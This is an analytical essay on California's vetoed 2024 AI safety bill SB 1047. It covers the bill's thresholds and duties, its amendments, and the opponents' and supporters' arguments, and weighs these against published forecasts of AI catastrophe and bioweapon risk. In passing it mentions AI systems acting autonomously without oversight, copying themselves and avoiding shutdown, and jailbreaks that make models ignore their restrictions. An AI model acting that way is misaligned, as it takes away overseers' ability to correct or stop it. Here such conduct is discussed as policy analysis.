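# The Case That SB 1047 Rested on Speculative Harms: AI Researchers and Investors Against California's 2024 AI Safety Bill

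## What SB 1047 would have required and who opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that cripples a power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

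Several American states were writing AI laws at the time, mostly about the outputs of AI systems. Utah required disclosure that a chatbot is a machine, and Colorado required developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 applied to how companies build and release models. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, Kohler (2024) judged in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, that no other state effort had caused as much controversy. Many opponents said that nobody had shown the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were likely, and that the bill itself would do real damage.

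### Which models the bill covered

An AI model of the kind at issue is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly using a huge body of data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Under the bill, a "computing cluster" had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would need a million seconds, about twelve days, to reach the threshold, and longer in reality because no training run uses all of a machine's theoretical capacity.

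Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for instance to answer medical questions or write in a company's house style. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Outsiders can do it freely only if they have the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, after which anyone can download, run and modify the model. In the 2024 debate, people usually called open-weight models "open source", though strictly an open-source release includes more than the weights.

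The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, is among the accounts that wrongly present these two conditions as alternatives. Defending the bill in July 2024, Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

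The bill also treated a company as the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that entailed, if it fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. In August 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) could name only three models whose training had exceeded that number of operations, one of them by estimate: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. The bill counted copies and lesser modifications of a covered model as its derivatives and extended some of the original developer's duties to them.

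The state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the two compute thresholds by the start of 2027 and every year after that. The dollar floors would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation.

### What counted as a critical harm

The duties all referred back to one defined term. A critical harm was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

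- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
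- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to what the software could do.

### What developers would have had to do

Most of the developer's duties would have applied before training began. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to be capable of a full shutdown, meaning stopping the training and operation of every copy under its control, which critics called the "kill switch". The bill's central requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer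 would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modification by others, and when the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would have made that judgment itself, without needing a licence or anyone's permission,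 and been accountable for it afterwards.

Other duties would have lasted as long as the model was in use. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

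The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

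### How the text changed

The description above covers the bill that reached the governor, but most of the famous attacks on SB 1047 targeted an earlier draft. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between introduction and final passage.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Changes or vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | First text |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five rounds of Senate amendments | The March text already provides for a new state oversight body |
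| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32 to 1 |
| 5 June, 20 June, 3 July | Summer amendments | The $100 million floor; shutdown limited to models in the developer's control |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with large amendments | See below |
| 19 and 22 August | Amended texts appear | These replace the 3 July text |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48 to 16 |
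| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30 to 9 |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The official record of the Assembly vote, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. Contemporary reports gave different figures. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, gave 41 to 9, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49 to 15. These were probably running tallies, since the Journal records members changing their votes on several other bills that day.

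The August amendments matter most for judging the opponents. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, an AI company the bill would have regulated. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said he had accepted some of the company's requests but not others.

The 3 July text required developers to certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury. Wiener argued that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model could not send anyone to jail. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the judgments involved were too imprecise for officers to swear to. The amendments removed the criminal penalty but still required a signed statement of compliance.

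The July version of the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue guidance, receive the certifications and, from 2027, adjust the definition of a covered model. The August amendments removed the division and gave the power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for the open-source community, industry, academics and several kinds of safety expert.

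The amendments also loosened the standard of care. Under the earlier version, developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the amended bill instead required "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met that standard, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies building similarly powerful models.

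The August amendments narrowed the state's power to sue. The final text tied the large penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, neither of which had to amount to a catastrophe. It listed court injunctions separately, without that condition. These limits are less absolute than those described in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, which reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. The final text also no longer included an express power to have a model shut down or deleted, which Andreessen Horowitz had quoted from the July text.

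One further change concerned fine-tuning. In July the test for a fine-tuned model had been compute alone. The $10 million floor came in August.

### The opponents and their documents

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled images helped start the modern AI boom. She had also founded a startup, World Labs. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and would damage open-source work and academic research, without addressing harms such as bias and deepfakes. Fortune published the piece on 6 August, when the 3 July text was still current. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to lead a group of researchers advising on future legislation (Fortune, 2024).

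Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, held that law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. His main article, *The Problem With California's AI Bill*, appeared in TIME on 29 August 2024, the day after the Assembly vote, so he had the amended text available. He had also criticised earlier drafts in his newsletter, *The Batch*.

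Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which also opposed the bill. He thought AI systems capable of the feared catastrophes were a long way off and that regulating research on them was premature. He argued this mainly in social media posts and interviews over the summer, so it is harder to tell which version of the bill each objection addressed.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that at the time had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies. On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused the firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator of misdescribing the bill to founders. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August with its main document on the bill, which Pirate Wires (2024) described as a 14-page letter. The letter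 addressed the 3 July text, which included the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. The firm argued that the bill would reach startups despite the $100 million floor, would favour closed models over open ones, and interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. It also argued that existing criminal law already covered bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

Several more letters about the same version of the bill followed within the week. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote on 6 August that the bill could stifle innovation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter of 7 August that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations active in open-source software and AI, sent a milder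 letter on 8 August. They supported the aim of responsible development and asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

Google, OpenAI and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. A joint letter that the trade association NetChoice (2024) published in late August acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but still urged a veto, because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

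### The supporters

The best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Bengio (2024) answered Li in Fortune with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* on 15 August, the day the committee approved the amendments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also backed the bill. The advocacy group Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, welcomed the Assembly vote in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). Anthropic moved to measured support after the August amendments, citing its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts, which pointed to serious misuse within a few years.

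## The forecasts behind the bill

SB 1047 was based on three kinds of prediction. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given time, for example that a model will soon be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk estimate is the probability that AI will cause a particular harm, such as human extinction, by a given time. A trend projection extends a measured quantity, in this case training compute, into the future.

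A person can believe one of these forecasts without believing the others. Someone can expect models to help with weapons within two years but think an attack unlikely, because few people want to commit one and the laboratory work is hard. Someone else can be sure that training compute will keep growing but doubt that the growth makes models dangerous.

The definition of a covered model depended on a projection that training runs would keep growing. According to Wiener, no released model had yet reached the threshold, so without that growth the bill would have had little to regulate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March text, also opens with recent advances in processing power. Because growth in compute is not harmful by itself, the argument for the bill was about what the larger models would be able to do.

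### What the supporters predicted

The bill's own forecast takes up one sentence of its findings. The California Legislature declared that future AI, without proper human control, "may also have the potential" to create new threats to public safety, including by helping biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to spread. The sentence contains two hedges, "may" and "potential", and gives no year. Findings explain why a legislature acted and impose no duties, so perhaps they didn't need to be precise. Readers had to look to the bill's supporters for estimates of how soon the danger would come or how likely it was.

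Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest answer in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, written on 7 August. They warned that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons. They thought the danger was growing because companies were also building autonomous agents, systems that take significant actions without human direction. The professors conceded that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks was uncertain but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. They saw a "real possibility" that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look even more clearly like a mistake "within a year", once the next generation of models was out.

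The article that Bengio published in Fortune a week later, with help from Wiener's office, was less specific. He called the bill a bare minimum against "foreseeable risks" but described no weapon or attack. His one concrete case was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material, against the developer's terms of use. That is a grave crime, but not one of the catastrophes the bill listed. Bengio argued that a developer cannot take a model back after publishing it, so with "much more capable models" on the way, lawmakers could not wait for someone to release one before they acted. This is a good reason to act early if the capability forecast is right, but it is not evidence for the forecast.

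On 9 September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and the hacking of essential services, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They also thought companies could feasibly test for such risks. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, endorsed the letter, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, signed it. Some signatories had seen unreleased work and were publicly contradicting employers that opposed the bill. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported.

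It is hard to see what could have proved the employees wrong. If two years had passed without a model helping anyone towards a weapon, they could have replied that "soon" meant a longer period, or that they had only written "may". The professors' "real possibility" is just as hard to disprove. To their credit, they were open about their uncertainty, but they could have expressed it as a rough probability. They could also have named a test and the score they expected a model to reach on it by a given year.

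### Published estimates of catastrophe and extinction

Others had published probabilities by mid-2024, but for much larger disasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran the survey in autumn 2023, and 15 percent of the people it contacted took part. It used three versions of a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and no participant saw more than one.

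| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and the wording probably affected their answers.

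Grace and colleagues themselves warned that expertise in AI is not the same as skill in forecasting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk outlook, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replied in its methods *FAQ* that researchers had given similar answers to four differently worded questions. In a later survey, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of researchers answering an open question named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two findings are compatible because a researcher can assign extinction a 5 percent probability and still worry more about something more likely.

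One result from the AI Impacts survey was much closer to the subject of SB 1047. Of the 1,345 participants who rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 73 percent thought that AI "letting dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. These ratings don't measure how likely participants thought the scenario was, since, as AI Impacts points out, a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

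The other main set of forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. (The institute's accounts differ on which group had 80 members; these figures are from its *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*) Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers scored the long-range questions partly by how well each person predicted the others' answers.

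The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gave these medians for disasters that AI would cause:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
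| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100 the AI experts' figure for catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction about eight times. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, however, and the experts as a whole were not a neutral sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent cause, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. (A reader quotes these figures from the tournament's report in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.)

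*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, found that after months of argument neither group had materially changed the other's views. But Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low probabilities.

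By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

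The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants' short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views of long-range risk. The scores are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI progress will be slow, but they do little to settle whether the experts were also right about the danger of extinction.

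### Which forecast the case for the bill needed

None of these probabilities is for the kind of harm that SB 1047 addressed. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage would have met the bill's definition of a critical harm. Smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones, so the superforecasters' 2.13 percent is at best a rough lower bound on the chance of a critical harm by 2100.

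According to Hadshar's summary of the tournament, participants with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, since the logistics would be daunting, millions of people live in remote places, and humans would defend themselves. These are strong reasons to doubt extinction, but much weaker reasons to doubt a single engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, because the attacker would not need to reach everyone.

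A legislator who thought AI would never cause human extinction could therefore have voted for SB 1047 without contradiction. To think its duties of testing and reasonable care were worthwhile, the legislator needed to believe there was a modest chance that one of the largest models would give an attacker serious help that an ordinary person could not find elsewhere.

The bill also left some of the forecasting to the developers, who could have released any model whose tests showed no unreasonable risk. But the written protocol, the shutdown capability and the yearly audit applied to every covered model, even harmless ones. To justify those fixed costs, a supporter needed some estimate of the chance of severe misuse and of how far the duties would lower it. Cutting the yearly chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point is worth $5 million a year, and the value would be far greater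 for an epidemic. Neither Bengio's article nor the professors' letter includes this kind of calculation.

Estimates of roughly the right kind appeared after the veto. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

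*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A legislator could accept either estimate and still think an epidemic unlikely in any given year.

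The biosecurity experts also estimated that, if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, precautions would cut the yearly risk from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent. The precautions included safeguards against "jailbreaking" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), closed weights, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. SB 1047 required neither closed weights nor DNA screening, so it could have achieved only part of that reduction.

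All of these figures assume that success on tests, or the ability to make a virus, would lead to more attacks. Later evidence has weakened the figures a little. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double.

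These results show why the supporters' vagueness mattered. The professors' "within a year" would have run out in August 2025. By then a model had matched top virologists on a demanding test, which a supporter could count as confirmation, but an opponent could reply that doing well on a test does not amount to enabling an attack. The letter can't settle the matter because the professors did not specify what would make the mistake evident.

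### What it takes to answer a forecast

People can reject a forecast without answering it. A full answer involves five things:

1. stating the forecast fairly, in terms its holders would accept;
2. meeting the evidence for it;
3. giving a rival estimate, or a reason for having none;
4. saying what would change one's mind;
5. weighing the cost of being wrong, in both directions.

The third allows for the supporters' imprecise wording. An opponent could fairly have declined to give a number because "may soon" is too vague to answer with a precise forecast, but would still have needed to say so and to deal with the other four.

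*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, paired 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 20 percent for the worried group. They explained that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. They would have become more worried if an independent evaluator had found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They also considered the stakes, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The worried group understood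 the sceptics' arguments but was not persuaded.

The professors' letter quotes a much weaker objection from unnamed AI investors, that SB 1047 rested on "science fiction scenarios". The phrase does not distinguish a machine takeover from a terrorist with a capable chatbot. As quoted, the investors address no evidence, give no estimate, and do not say what would change their minds or what would follow if they were wrong. Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. That reply also neglects the consequences of being wrong, since companies would have had to pay for the protocols and audits even if the danger never came.

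## What it means to call a harm speculative

Opponents of SB 1047 usually called the harms it addressed "speculative", "hypothetical", "theoretical" or "science fiction". A critic who uses one of these terms may mean that the harm has never happened, that nobody knows how it could happen, that nobody can estimate how likely it is, or that it is unlikely. These are separate objections that call for different replies.

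| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The harm has never happened | A case of it |
| It has no known mechanism | An account of the steps, with evidence that a model can carry them out |
| Nobody can estimate its probability | Similar past events, a tested theory, or forecasters with a good record on such questions |
| Its probability is low | A better-founded higher estimate, or a demonstration that even a low probability justifies the law |

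The claim that a harm has never happened is the easiest to prove but the weakest argument against a law, because it was true of every kind of disaster before the first one. A low probability is a much better argument, because it directly affects whether the precautions are worth taking. But a critic who says the probability is low can't also claim that nobody can estimate it.

### Which objection each opponent made

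NetChoice, a trade association, made the charge most plainly, calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because there were "no real-world examples" of anyone misusing a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but both sides were asking the legislature to act on predictions. SB 1047 had never been in force, so nobody could point to a startup or an open-source project that it had damaged either.

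In her letter to Wiener of 7 August, Representative Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or dangerous weapons resulting from advanced models. She contrasted the bill's "hypothetical existential risks" with demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes and job losses. Most of this amounts to saying that the harm had not happened. Her footnote doesn't support the stronger reading of "little scientific evidence", that researchers had looked for a mechanism and failed to find one. It cites a paper on open models by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who had found existing research insufficient to establish how much risk such models add.

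Lofgren also argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill made their legal duties depend on such tests. This is a serious objection to the bill's design, but it also weakens her point about the evidence, because the failure to find a danger is not very reassuring when there is no good test for it.

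Wiener replied on 11 August, denying that the bill was about existential risk and naming the harms he had in mind, including new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He cited press reports that national security experts thought models were approaching a dangerous level of capability with biological weapons, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal standards agency NIST had all listed such weapons as a concern. So he offered a mechanism and some expert testimony, but no past case and no probability. The testimony was uneven, since a company that lists a danger as possible has not shown that its models pose it. Researchers still dispute how much AI models help people to make biological weapons.

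Wiener was more convincing on the other two points. NIST had already published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and he argued that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never act. As for the neglected harms, California's legislators were considering them alongside SB 1047. They had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still alive, including bills on deepfakes, election material and automated discrimination.

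That reply also covers much of what Li wrote in Fortune. Her complaint that the bill did not address "bias and deepfakes" is about priorities and fits none of the four objections. She also wrote that the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", which reads like a concession that the issues were real. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known sceptic about the abilities of language models, answered her in an open letter. He was right that she had made no concrete suggestion for dealing with mass casualties, large cyberattacks or serious crimes committed by autonomous models. She offered to work with Wiener on a better law but did not describe one. Marcus also thought she had overstated the burden on developers, because the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters and did not require them to foresee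 every use. He supported the bill because nobody had made another serious proposal, but that reason is incomplete, since a bad law can be worse than none.

Ng's phrase "hypothetical harms" means only that the harms had not happened. Calling them "science fiction" also implies that there is no known way for them to happen. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his newsletter's readers after the veto, Ng (2024) wrote of "speculative risks that have little basis in science" and of science-fiction narratives about "dangerous AI superintelligence". This criticism, like the investors' use of "science fiction", is more persuasive about a machine that escapes all human control than about a criminal who uses a model to break into a power company.

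None of these four opponents gave a probability. LeCun, who thought dangerous AI was a long way off, came closest to calling the harms unlikely.

### The argument from unreliable probabilities

Two Princeton computer scientists made a more careful case that policymakers should not act on such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, were writing about human extinction, and their essay doesn't discuss SB 1047. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

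1. A government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons, and a bare probability is not a reason.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from similar past events, from a theory that people have grounds to trust, or from a record of accurate forecasts on comparable questions.
3. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
4. Nobody has a theory from which to calculate its probability.
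5. No forecaster has a record that would show skill at predicting it.
6. Governments should therefore not base costly restrictions on estimates of this risk.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a "reference class". Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20 percent or so depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. For extinction by AI, the reference classes forecasters have tried include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a projection from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance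 of extinction, but would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. A similar estimate for AI would require predicting technological progress and the behaviour of governments. Attempts so far have estimated, for instance, how much computing power would match a human brain, but that wouldn't show whether anyone could control the resulting AI.

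A forecaster's track record is scored by comparing the probabilities they gave with what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the usual scores hardly penalise a forecaster for overstating the probability of rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, with a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic score is of order ε, so over all events it is of order ε². Because chance gives each score a variance of about 0.1, detecting this advantage takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

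Those enormous numbers apply only if the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the number of questions needed falls to roughly a hundred thousand under either rule. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand are enough. A forecasting tournament could therefore expose a habit of exaggerating rare events, provided it had enough rare events to ask about. But nobody has a thousand questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the problem with track records is largely the same as the lack of a reference class.

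Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and many forecasters belong to circles that worry about extinction. In the 2022 tournament described above, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12 percent chance by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance too close to zero to show on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict others bear the burden of proof.

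That last step is open to challenge. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a prediction about an unprecedented event with no reference class. Requiring a justified probability would also count against nuclear deterrence, on which governments spend heavily without a reliable estimate of how likely nuclear war is. Few people think they should stop until they have one.

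The bigger difficulty in applying this argument to SB 1047, though, is that it is about extinction, while much of what the bill called critical harm has reference classes. Criminals and states have attacked infrastructure for decades. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which did not involve a language model, did around $10 billion of damage worldwide by a White House estimate, twenty times the bill's threshold. Estimating how much AI adds to this kind of risk is hard, but the difficulty is an ordinary one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, are useful for policy.

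They also recommend policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". SB 1047's whistleblower protections plausibly meet that standard. The yearly audits and the release ban less clearly do, because they have real downsides.

### How likely a harm must be to justify a law

A legislator doesn't need an exact probability to decide whether such a cost is worthwhile. It is enough to know whether the probability is above or below a break-even point. Suppose a law costs C a year, and without it a harm of size H has a probability p of happening in any given year. If the law removes a fraction r of that risk, it prevents an average of p × r × H of damage a year. It pays for itself when this exceeds C, or in other words when

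p > C / (rH).

The table gives the break-even probability for a hypothetical law that costs $50 million a year. The figures are illustrative and not estimates of what SB 1047 would have cost or achieved.

| Size of the harm | Law removes 1% of the risk | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Never pays | 100% | 20% |
| $5 billion | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If the law reduced risk by 10 percent, it would break even on a $500 million harm only if that harm were otherwise certain to happen every year. For a $100 billion harm, its benefits would exceed its costs if the yearly probability were just above 0.5 percent. A disaster that large is not far-fetched. It would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules.

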